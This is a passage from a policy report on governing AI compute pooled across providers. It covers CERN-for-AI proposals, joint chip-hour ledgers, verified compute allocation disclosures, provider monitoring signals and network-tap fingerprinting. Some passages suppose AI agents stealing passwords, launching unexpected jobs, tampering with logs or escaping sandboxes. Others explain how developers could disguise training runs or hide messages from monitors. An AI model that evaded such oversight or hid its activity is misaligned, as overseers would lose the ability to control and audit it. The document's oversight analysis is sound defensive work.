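Even the open projects have someone in a powerful position. On the network behind Covenant-72B, the validator with the largest financial stake keeps the saved copies of the model that latecomers load, according to Templar, which ran the training. The network is part of Bittensor, a larger blockchain system that pays participants in its own currency. On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor because Jacob Steeves, one of the system's founders, held effective control over it, The Block's *'It is decentralization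 theatre'* (2026) reported. Covenant AI accused him of suspending its payments, among other things, but Steeves denied being able to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, Bittensor's rules hadn't made clear to one of its main developers who could cut off payments. A pool of AI compute providers would need to settle who has that power before its first dispute.

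### Proposals for a CERN for AI

A "CERN for AI" would be a joint laboratory with its own large supply of chips. Some proposals under this name are for a public research centre that would help Europe keep up with American companies, and others are for one that would concentrate on safety. The most restrictive proposals would make the laboratory the only place allowed to train the most advanced models.

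Most of the computing for CERN's experiments happens outside CERN, but AI training is harder to spread across sites than the processing of collision data. The distributed Pluralis-8B run got 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a comparable run on H100 chips in one data centre. A joint facility would therefore probably do its main training at one large site.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because machines can generate the model's attempts at tasks separately and send them in for scoring. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project with over 800 participating machines, used four times as much compute for generating attempts as for updating the model. A tiered AI facility could therefore train centrally and leave much of the reinforcement learning and testing to national centres. The model can act as an agent during those stages, so the national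 centres would need monitoring at least as good as the main site's.

Europe's planned AI gigafactories are probably the closest current project to voluntary pooling of compute. The programme aims for up to seven facilities with more than €20 billion of private investment, according to Scientific Computing World's *EuroHPC launches AI Gigafactories call to expand Europe's sovereign AI computing capacity*. Industry will lead them, and a consortium may build on one site or several, even in different countries (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC's governing board will choose the winners with help from independent experts, and member states will have no role in evaluating the bids. The original deadline was 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates in December and February.

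The public side will buy computing time from the winning consortia. This doesn't automatically give it the right to inspect other customers' jobs, so the purchase contracts would have to provide for oversight. At CERN, governments sit on the council that runs the laboratory, and in WLCG the funding agencies approve how much compute the experiments receive. A joint AI laboratory could copy both arrangements, but it would also need somebody with the authority to stop a run within minutes, which a council cannot do.

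Critics can point out that particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value, so countries lose little by sharing the results, while an advanced AI model is valuable to whoever controls it. Supporters can answer by proposing to limit the laboratory to work that members are willing to share, such as safety tests and methods for monitoring agents. That would make agreement more likely, but companies would still train the most capable models.

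Concentrating the best chips and models at one site would also attract thieves, and a government that controlled the site could shut the other members out. Splitting the work among several countries weakens that government's control but gives intruders more places to attack, as the research grid's experience with stolen credentials shows. Members could instead require at least two of them to approve any release of the model weights, wherever the machines are.

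A public project may also be too slow. WLCG's sites need about a year to buy ordinary hardware, and the gigafactory consortia haven't yet been chosen. Renting existing capacity would be quicker, but the laboratory would then depend on the companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

### Whether pooling makes oversight easier

The table compares the pools in operation. The last two columns are mostly inferences from each party's role, because the organisers say much more about access than about responsibility.

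| Pool | Who contributes | Who allocates | Who can stop a job | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Public agencies, companies and non-profits | NAIRR, within each supplier's rules | The supplier running the machine | Depends on the supplier's terms and ordinary law |
| EuroHPC AI factories | The EU and participating countries | EuroHPC | The centre hosting the machine | Depends on access terms and ordinary law |
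| BOINC projects | Members of the public | The project; volunteers choose which projects to join | The project, or a volunteer on one machine | Mainly the project |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 chips | The validator, by accepting or rejecting work | Each participant on its own machines | No obvious single party |
| Pluralis-8B | Owners of suitable chips, and Pluralis | Pluralis | Pluralis | Probably Pluralis, as organiser |

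A single allocation office does have an advantage over separate providers. It sees every request to the pool, so it could notice that one team had split a large project into several small applications. It could also require all users to keep the same types of logs and name emergency contacts. In the example of developer D, an office that allocated the compute at A, B and C would know that D had jobs at all three, and could warn B and C as soon as A reported a problem.

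An application describes only what a team plans to do, and EuroHPC's two-day checks take place before the work starts. NAIRR's usage data and progress reports give some idea of what happened afterwards. To catch D's agents using a stolen password, the office would need live information from the clusters, which the suppliers would have to agree to provide.

Contributors can also leave. Pluralis-8B kept training through 607 departures in 40 days because the system could shift work to other machines. A company that supplied a third of the chips used to train a frontier model would be much harder to replace. It could threaten to leave when the office asked awkward questions, which might deter the office from pursuing them. A notice period like WLCG's would weaken the threat.

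Compute outside the pool is a bigger problem. NAIRR's partners decide what to offer and don't have to include the clusters where they train their own models. If A, B and C each put 5% of their chips into a pool, D could submit its routine experiments there and train its most capable model on the other 95%. The office would then have good records of D's routine experiments, which least need oversight. Commercial rivals would have further reasons to hold back their best hardware.

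Training over the internet could make more compute hard to monitor. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training spread across several clusters from training that relies on contributions from a community. They warn that a shift to such methods could make training harder to detect and shut down. Covenant-72B shows why shutdown could be difficult, since every participant held a complete copy of the model and could have continued alone, though more slowly.

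Splitting the model can have the opposite effect. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, so contributors could not have continued the run without it. If A, B and C each held a different stage of D's model, any of them could halt the training by switching off its part. D could resume it elsewhere if it had saved copies of every stage and had enough other chips. The arrangement would also slow the training, and C, as D's competitor, could halt the run for commercial reasons.

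## Accounting for compute spread over several providers

To check developer D's total compute use across providers A, B and C, someone has to collect the figures from all three, convert them to one unit and make sure none is missing or counted twice.

### Measuring a training run

The number of operations in a training run depends on the hardware and how long it ran:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

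A chip's peak speed is the highest speed its manufacturer gives for it. Chips never sustain this speed for a whole run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve.

Suppose developer D uses 30,000 chips at provider A, 20,000 at provider B and 10,000 at provider C, each for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of it. The compute used at A is then 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

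| Provider | Chips | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 64.8 million | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 10,000 | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 60,000 | 129.6 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

Lawmakers have used totals like these as thresholds for extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach for the EU AI Act. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, D is below it at every site, but its total is almost twice the threshold. A, B and C could each check their own records honestly and find nothing to report.

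A provider can easily count chips and seconds, but utilisation is harder to measure. D can work it out from the speed of its training, but A can't do so from a bill. This matters here because if A's chips had achieved 43% of their peak, A's part alone would have exceeded 10²⁶. From chip-hours alone, A can calculate a maximum of 2.3 × 10²⁶ by assuming full speed throughout. A rule that made providers report whenever this maximum passed 10²⁶ would cover A and B (whose maximum is 1.6 × 10²⁶) but not C. It would also cover many runs that never came near the threshold.

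A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, for example, is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. If D worked out its utilisation against the 16-bit peak and someone else multiplied that percentage by the 8-bit peak, the total would double. The parties therefore have to record which peak they used.

D's records allow a second estimate, using the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token. If D's model has 1 trillion parameters and D trains it on 15.5 trillion tokens at A, the rule gives 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the hardware formula. A small gap between the two estimates is normal, because developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory, and failed attempts use chip time without improving the final model. A large gap would be worth asking about.

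The rule of thumb doesn't suit the reinforcement learning at B and C, where much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks. Whether those operations count towards a legal threshold depends on how the law defines training. If only the main training at A counted, D would be just below 10²⁶.

### What a joint ledger should record

A joint ledger would combine the providers' figures in one set of records, kept by a body that all of them accept. Each entry would give a number of chip-hours and at least four other fields:

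- **Customer:** a code that refers to the same company at every provider, whichever account or subsidiary placed the order.
- **Project:** a code for the model or training run. Without it, the ledger's keeper could add up all of D's work but not the compute behind one model.
- **Period:** start and end times in a single time zone, with new entries at least daily.
- **Chip type:** the exact model of chip, plus the numerical precision if the provider knows it.

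Cloud companies already hold most of the information needed to account for compute spread over several providers. According to Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, customers must state the hardware they want and for how long, and providers know who their customers are from identity and payment details. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using coded identifiers instead of legal names. Overall, they conclude that providers could probably detect a customer dividing up a training run to avoid regulation.

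The project code is the hardest field to fill in, because providers don't normally look at a customer's software or data. D would have to supply it with each order, and an auditor would have to check that D used the same project code at all three sites.

The length of the reporting period can determine whether a warning comes in time. Suppose D finishes 90 days of main training at A and then starts work at B and C on the same day. Its total would pass 10²⁶ on the seventh day at B and C. With daily entries, the ledger's keeper could predict this and warn whoever needed to act. If the providers reported only at the end of each contract, the keeper would find out nearly three months late.

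There is already a legal precedent for adding up compute across sites. Under a US export rule of November 2026, computing power available to certain foreign customers can be counted across "linked data centers", according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

#### Double counting

Several companies can truthfully report the same chips. According to State of AI's *Compute Index*, Oracle owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene and leases them to OpenAI, while the developer Crusoe built the site and is its landlord. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips there between June and August 2026. If all three companies entered those chips in a ledger, the total would be 393,000.

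D's providers could also count the same chips twice if one of them sublets. Suppose B owns only 15,000 of the 20,000 chips D uses there and leases the other 5,000 from C. B reports all 20,000, and C reports 15,000, including the 5,000 it leased to B. The ledger then contains 65,000 chips, and D's total is too high by 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Chip-hours would be counted only once if the company that assigns jobs to the machines reported them and everyone else in the chain reported only the lease. Each group of machines would also need an identification number so that the ledger's keeper could match the lease with the usage.

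Public estimates don't need such a strict rule. Epoch AI publishes one set of figures for the owners of AI chips and another for their users. Epoch AI (2026) attributes Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, although Anthropic uses many of them, so adding the two sets together would count some chips twice. Epoch AI also attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. That is reasonable for describing the industry, but companies would dispute the attributions if their legal duties depended on them.

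#### Mixed chip types

Adding chip-hours without converting them to operations can also be misleading. Suppose C's 10,000 chips are a newer type with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. C still supplies 21.6 million of the 129.6 million chip-hours, or one-sixth. But at the same 40% utilisation it now supplies one-third of the operations, and D's total rises from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to 2.3 × 10²⁶.

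Converting by peak speed solves only part of the problem. If D's software suits the newer chips less well and they achieve only 30% of their peak, C's part falls from 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations to 5.8 × 10²⁵. Until AI providers have an agreed benchmark like the LHC grid's, they would do better to store the unconverted chip-hours for each chip type and publish the conversion ratios separately. If a ratio proved wrong, the ledger's keeper could recalculate old totals without asking A, B and C for their records again.

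### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a more ambitious accounting scheme that covers what companies use their compute for as well as how much they use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report both and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wants companies to slow the development of more capable models, and argues that nobody can trust a promise to do so without knowing what the compute is being used for. Companies could use the same accounts for joint oversight without agreeing to slow down.

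Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how it would work in four steps.

Each company keeps a database that records the chip-hours, chip type and time of every job. The other fields depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | User | Content recorded | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The employee responsible | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; any agent that started it |
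| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens and, usually, the transcript | Whether the results feed into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal access key | Model, number of tokens and, usually, the transcript | Whether the results feed into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The employee or team responsible | Model, number of tokens and, usually, the transcript | The jobs it monitors |

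The company wouldn't keep transcripts for customers whose terms forbid storing their data. One sample log entry shows an employee's research job using 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, with the names of the training script and dataset.

The links between jobs would also help after an incident. If an agent at B launched an unexpected job at C, D's investigators could trace the job back to the agent, provided the agent hadn't tampered with the log.

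**Classification.** The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. It then uses AI systems and human reviewers to sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, including research that also improves safety. Examples are training a stronger model, experimenting with algorithms and preparing training data. The company also estimates how much compute is idle because machines are faulty, kept as spares, or newly installed and not yet in use.

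The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. The report includes the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that the company labelled as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute under that label were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. One sample would often miss a smaller error, but reports every two weeks would provide 26 samples a year. Reviewers would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

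Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The reports would later move to a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial filings.

An independent auditor verifies the disclosure. In Lifland's account, the auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is allocated as stated and that the company has no other compute. Confirming the latter requires an inventory of chips as well as a record of jobs.

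The proposal gives example shares for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the first two rows as capabilities compute, so capabilities compute falls from 66% to 20%. (The 1% is the difference between their stated 20% and the 19% for research.) These figures are hypothetical, though 66% is close to the estimated share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to training, research and internal use. That category is broader than capabilities compute, and spending is only a rough guide to chip-hours.

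#### Rented compute and the 6% estimate

The scheme covers rented compute, because the database has to include all the compute a company uses, whoever owns it. D's disclosure would therefore include all 60,000 chips in the example. C also develops models and might publish its own disclosure. If so, C would have to leave out the chips it rents to D or label them separately. Otherwise, anyone who added up the two disclosures would count those chips twice.

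The harder problem is compute that never enters D's database. Dean and Larsen name external compute, along with misclassified research, as one of the two areas where a report is most likely to go wrong, even if nobody sets out to deceive. They recommend that each report explicitly rule out such activity.

An explicit statement would give a regulator something to hold D to, but it wouldn't help an auditor find a provider that D had failed to mention. The auditor could ask A, B and C to confirm D's chip-hours, much as financial auditors ask a client's banks to confirm its balances. But the auditor would learn of a fourth provider only if that provider reported D's usage to a joint ledger without waiting for D to name it. The two schemes would work better together, since the ledger is better for establishing how much compute D used, and D's disclosure is better for establishing what it was used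 for.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies might be under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but no trial has tested this estimate. In a copy of the essay posted the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

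Even if the estimate is right, 6% may be too much for some purposes. If it refers to a company's total compute, a developer with a million chips could have 60,000 unaccounted for, as many as D uses for its entire run. The same essay discusses a 15% cap on capabilities compute. A company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The error would matter less to a provider that only wanted to know roughly how much of D's work took place elsewhere.

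No government has adopted the scheme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed five principles for AI legislation in the same month, including auditing and limits on the speed of development. Compute disclosure isn't one of the five headings, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a speed limit without knowing how much compute a company uses for research.

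### Checking one record against another

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify because three kinds of records provide evidence of it, and different companies often keep them.

| Record | Usually kept by | Good evidence of | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
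| Job logs | The developer | Project, purpose and utilisation | Any compute the developer leaves out |
| Bills and reservations | Each provider | Customer, chip type and hours charged | Purpose, utilisation and other providers |
| Power readings | The site operator or electricity supplier | The most chips that could have been running, and when activity rose or fell | Which customer used the power, if the site has several |

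Bills are a useful check because D wants to pay for fewer chip-hours and the provider wants to charge for more, so an error in either direction should lead to a complaint. They are a weaker check if D pays a fixed price for reserved capacity. For example, Anthropic's bills from Amazon need not match its usage, because the contract sets a minimum spend.

To use power as a check, someone has to convert it into chips. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak demand with this formula:

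power = rated power of a chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The factor of 1.82 allows for other equipment in the servers, such as ordinary processors and storage. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power use divided by the power its computing equipment uses. If each chip is rated at 700 watts, like an H100, and the PUE is 1.2, D's 10,000 chips at C would need up to 15.3 megawatts.

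Suppose C bills D for the full 21.6 million chip-hours but D's log contains only 18 million. The missing 3.6 million equal 15 days on all 10,000 chips. If the log has nothing for the final 15 days, an auditor could look at the cluster's power readings for those days. A large drop would suggest that the chips were idle and D paid for time it didn't use. If the power stayed near 15 megawatts, the chips were probably working, which would mean either that D's log is incomplete or that C was running another customer's jobs on machines it had already charged to D.

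This works only if C meters D's part of the site separately. An electricity company's readings are more independent of C, but they may combine the power use of hundreds of tenants. If C supplies both the bill and the power data, an error in its list of machines might affect both.

Public power figures are too imprecise to settle a disagreement about a single run. *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch AI converts OpenAI's annual power figures into computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips stay in use for several years and that each year's additions resemble what Nvidia sold that year. Those assumptions are reasonable for tracking a whole company, but an auditor examining D's 15 missing days would need readings from the machines.

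Even if all three records agreed, they wouldn't establish what D was doing. A large capabilities experiment might be logged as safety research, and the bill and power reading would still be consistent with the logs. Detailed measurements of a running job can, however, give clues to its type.

### Trade secrets, unclear categories and cost

Companies have good reason to keep some of this information private. A rival that saw D's chip-hours rise sharply might guess that a new model was on the way, and descriptions of individual projects could reveal research ideas. C, which competes with D, would be especially interested in how much compute D was using at A and B.

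A recent review at Anthropic shows how a company may handle the conflict between outside oversight and commercial secrecy. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions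 made METR's work harder to check.

METR studied the speed of research and did not audit Anthropic's chip-hours, so its review is only indirect evidence about compute disclosures. Still, the review suggests that a developer may show an outsider sensitive data if the developer can control what becomes public. Lifland's scheme could work that way, since he considers public reports desirable but less necessary than the audit. The public would then have to trust the auditor's account of the result, as Infobae notes of METR's findings. Companies might agree to publish a table of six percentages, because it would probably reveal much less than the evidence Anthropic withheld.

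Technical safeguards could reduce what even the auditor sees. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would observe network traffic, check it by repeating some of the computation, and produce a disclosure in an agreed format. The company would rely on the system to release nothing else. For a joint ledger, a simpler precaution might be enough, such as the keeper showing A, B and C only their own entries and warning them when D's total passes a threshold.

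Capabilities research is difficult to separate from other research. Suppose D trains its model to follow instructions more reliably. This may make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful, so the proposal counts it as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many edge cases exist. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use "non-capabilities" compute in ways that greatly improve their models. This helps with small projects, but someone still has to judge which projects would bring large improvements.

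Another option is to limit all research together. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for R&D. Auditors would then need to separate research from serving customers, which is probably easier than separating safety research from capabilities research. But safety research would compete with other research for the capped compute. Providers that only want to know the size of D's run don't need to classify it, since its purpose doesn't affect the number of operations.

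Some parts of the scheme would cost far more than others. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so reporting them in a common format should be cheap. Classifying thousands of research jobs and paying auditors to check the results would cost more. METR's review took 11 weeks, but Dean and Larsen envision a report every two weeks. Auditors could keep up only if software did most of the routine checking and people looked closely at a sample.

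*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that policies like this should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks from automated AI research turn out to be unlikely. They should also avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. A ledger of chip-hours would probably meet the first condition, because D and its providers could also use it to resolve billing disputes and trace incidents. The case for full classification depends more on whether one thinks governments or companies will need to limit research. Fixed costs would also burden small developers more, which is a reason to apply the detailed audit only to companies that train the most capable models.

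## What compute providers can monitor

Compute providers can partly infer what a developer's chips were doing, which bills don't record, by measuring the machines. This works because training a large model and answering users' requests place different loads on chips, networks and power supplies.

### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers and watch for money laundering. It gives them four roles.

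- **Securer:** The provider protects models, training data and related secrets from theft. It guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps customers' systems apart, while customers protect their own accounts and code.
- **Record keeper:** The provider keeps information on who used its machines and how much, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer later.
- **Verifier:** The provider actively checks who its customers are and whether their jobs match what they declared.
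- **Enforcer:** The provider limits or cuts off compute for customers who break the rules.

Some of these roles are much easier than others. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping highly feasible because providers already hold most of the records for billing and maintenance. Providers can also easily suspend an account, but they normally can't suspend a single model, because they would have to see the customer's code or data to know which model a job was running. In the 2019 drill, research sites cut off a whole physics experiment by suspending one account, and a provider could make the same mistake. Providers' usual security measures are probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers do their part, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers.

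Heim and colleagues keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider that finds a violation might report it without cutting off the customer, and a regulator might order a cut-off based on information from the police. This separation would be useful if a provider found a suspicious job run by a developer it competes with.

### Signals that don't require reading customers' data

The table lists the main signals that Heim and colleagues identified.

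| Signal | What it indicates | Do providers collect it? | How easily a customer could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | Whether the customer could train a large model | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Hours in use | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Some do | Possible, but at a substantial cost in efficiency |
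| Traffic between servers | Which servers are working on the same job | Some do | Possible, but could be costly |
| Activity inside each chip | How many operations it performs | Some do | Possible, but would probably slow the job |

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider's own software runs beneath the customer's and may be able to read the activity counters in each chip. With "bare metal" machines, the customer controls all the software. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that frontier developers rent bare-metal clusters and generally allow the operator no more than read-only access. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.) For the largest training runs, the provider would therefore probably have only the coarser signals it gets from running the network and measuring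 power.

### Separating training from serving users

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The servers would exchange data in regular patterns that depended on how the developer divided the model among them. Little traffic would enter or leave the cluster during the run.

Serving users should look different from training because requests arrive from outside, answers go back, and the load rises and falls with demand. If provider A saw 30,000 chips draw steady power for weeks while sending almost nothing to the internet, D would probably be training a model. D would probably be serving customers if power use instead followed the working day and the cluster sent out a constant stream of small messages.

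Providers often already collect such measurements to understand their customers' workloads and improve the service. Heim and colleagues learned this from interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024.

Reinforcement learning, which D runs at B and C, is harder to recognise because generating attempts at tasks uses the chips much as answering users does. A lack of outside users would be a clue that the work is training, but agents that can browse the web would generate outside traffic too. Heim and colleagues judged classification "likely feasible" for large-scale main training and serving, but made no such claim for reinforcement learning.

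The same signals could sometimes reveal a control incident. In a cluster that normally sends little to the internet, a new outside connection would stand out even if the provider couldn't read its contents. To recognise a breach like the one from OpenAI's sandboxes, B would need D to tell it which machines should be offline.

### How accurate classification is

The best-known experiments that Heim and colleagues cite used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from over 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on these data distinguished jobs across ten model architectures (basic neural network designs) with 95% accuracy. Other researchers achieved similar accuracy on scientific supercomputers, in some cases from power draw alone.

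These experiments date from 2017 to 2022, before anyone had built a cluster the size of Colossus 1. Distinguishing architectures is also a different task from distinguishing training from serving. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers tested few types and sizes of machine and mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than a provider would encounter. The results therefore provide little evidence about customers who try to avoid detection.

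A classifier's overall accuracy combines missed training runs and false alarms into one figure. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 20 of which are large training runs, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind of job. It would flag 19 of the 20 large training runs and 499 of the other 9,980 jobs, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by ignoring jobs that are too small to matter. If that left 100 jobs, including the same 20 training runs, the classifier would flag 19 training runs and about 4 others, which staff could check by hand. Heim and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind. In their suggested procedure, the provider:

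1. lists the hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model;
2. collects measurements from known jobs on those configurations;
3. sets thresholds or trains a classifier on the measurements;
4. confirms the identity of anyone who rents such a configuration and asks what they will use it for;
5. compares the declaration with the classifier's result and investigates if they disagree or the result is uncertain.

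The declaration makes the classifier's task easier, because the provider only has to check whether D's account is plausible. It also lets D explain an unusual job before the provider reports anything to a regulator.

A customer could disguise a job as something else, though this usually wastes compute. A disguise that wasted 10% of D's run would waste about 13 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues suggest that losses of this size could make many disguises too expensive, but a developer that expected a regulator to stop its run might accept them. New training methods and new chips also alter the pattern that the classifier has learned, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Providers would have to keep retraining their classifiers and hire people to try to fool them.

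None of these signals can establish which data D used or whether it ran a required safety test. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which can produce evidence about a job without exposing its code and data. D might use one to prove it ran a particular test. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated this use in working data centres, and that less research had gone into applying it to training.

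### Network taps and fingerprints

A network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable, could let an auditor later check a developer's account of its work without reading the data when it is copied. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one, but recovering the data from a hash is impractical.

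Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. The process would work as follows:

1. A gateway device evens out the timing of the traffic and overwrites spare fields in its headers, so that nobody can hide messages there.
2. The device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter gives the data centre's operator the same signal, which lets the operator confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
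3. The operator keeps the original data for an agreed period.
4. The auditor later selects some hashes, and the operator supplies the matching data to an isolated computing facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether it produces the recorded output.

The auditor would need to check only a sample:

chance of finding undeclared work = 1 − (1 − undeclared share)^(number of checks)

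If 1% of the recorded traffic came from undeclared work, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including some of it. But a failed check wouldn't prove cheating. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that a hardware error could also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

These designs assume that the owner of the hardware also holds the data, which isn't true of rented clusters. If A installed the taps, D would have to keep the original data and answer the auditor's requests. D would also have to load its model into the checking facility so that the facility could repeat the computation. D might agree to this if a neutral auditor controlled the facility, but would probably object if C did.

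Network taps at the edge of a data centre work better for monitoring a model that is serving users than one that is being trained. When a model serves users, requests and answers cross the monitored boundary, which the *System overview* suggests drawing around groups of only a few hundred chips. During training, most traffic stays inside the cluster, so an auditor would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its internal network, which carries far more data. Taps at the edge don't prevent a hidden training run, but they are meant to stop its results from leaving unnoticed.

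When D moves a saved model from A to B, taps at both sites could in principle record matching fingerprints, which would provide an independent check on a shared record of model versions. But the taps would hash groups of network packets without detecting where a file begins or ends. To compare records, A and B would have to agree on how to divide the traffic or also record a hash of the whole file.

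Some of the parts already exist, according to the *System overview* and Cankaya and colleagues.

| Part | Stage of development |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy and timestamp traffic | In commercial use; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to monitor its stock-exchange network |
| A device that removes hidden messages from traffic | Rice University researchers built one from a programmable switch; no hardwired version exists |
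| High-speed hashing on programmable chips | Researchers have mostly solved the problem, but the overview's author knows of no commercial product |
| The complete gateway | A design that still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it |
| Optical taps on a training cluster's internal network | The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether they work at the necessary speeds |
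| The isolated checking facility | A proposed design |

Nobody had built the complete gateway, so the delay it would add had not been measured. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to keep that delay as small as possible. They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The *System overview* sets a target for the cost of the whole system: less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

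Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warned in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that parties could probably get around taps and power sensors until the technology improved substantially. They were considering governments determined to conceal violations. Companies that share a contract and can sue each other might be satisfied with ordinary commercial taps and an auditor they all trust, which would be quicker to set up.

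### Gaps between providers

Even good monitoring at A, B and C would produce three separate sets of records. NIST's draft *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges*, published on 21 August 2026, identifies 23 security and compliance problems that are unique to using several clouds or much worse when doing so. Coker (2026) summarises the main difficulties in *NIST Warns of Unique Security Risks in Multi-Cloud Environments*.

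**Identities.** Each provider has its own system for deciding who may do what, so customers struggle to apply the same rules everywhere. They may also be unable to check whether every provider requires a second proof of identity at login, or what access rules the providers' own suppliers follow. One of D's agents might appear under three unrelated account names. If B reported that "job 4471" had stolen a password, C could not tell which agent that was unless D had given the agent an identifier that worked at both sites.

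Some providers don't send customers timely or complete information about incidents. Providers also report incidents and software flaws in different formats. Software can convert between formats, but it can't restore details that a provider never recorded. Reports of software flaws also arrive at different times, so a customer that uses two providers might patch its systems at one while the same flaw remains unpatched at the other.

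Providers differ in which security tasks they leave to the customer. They may refuse customers the access needed to monitor the service independently or scan it for flaws. They also often withhold their recovery plans for security reasons, and typically don't share the results of testing them. A customer could therefore assume that its provider was monitoring a part of the system that the provider considered the customer's responsibility.

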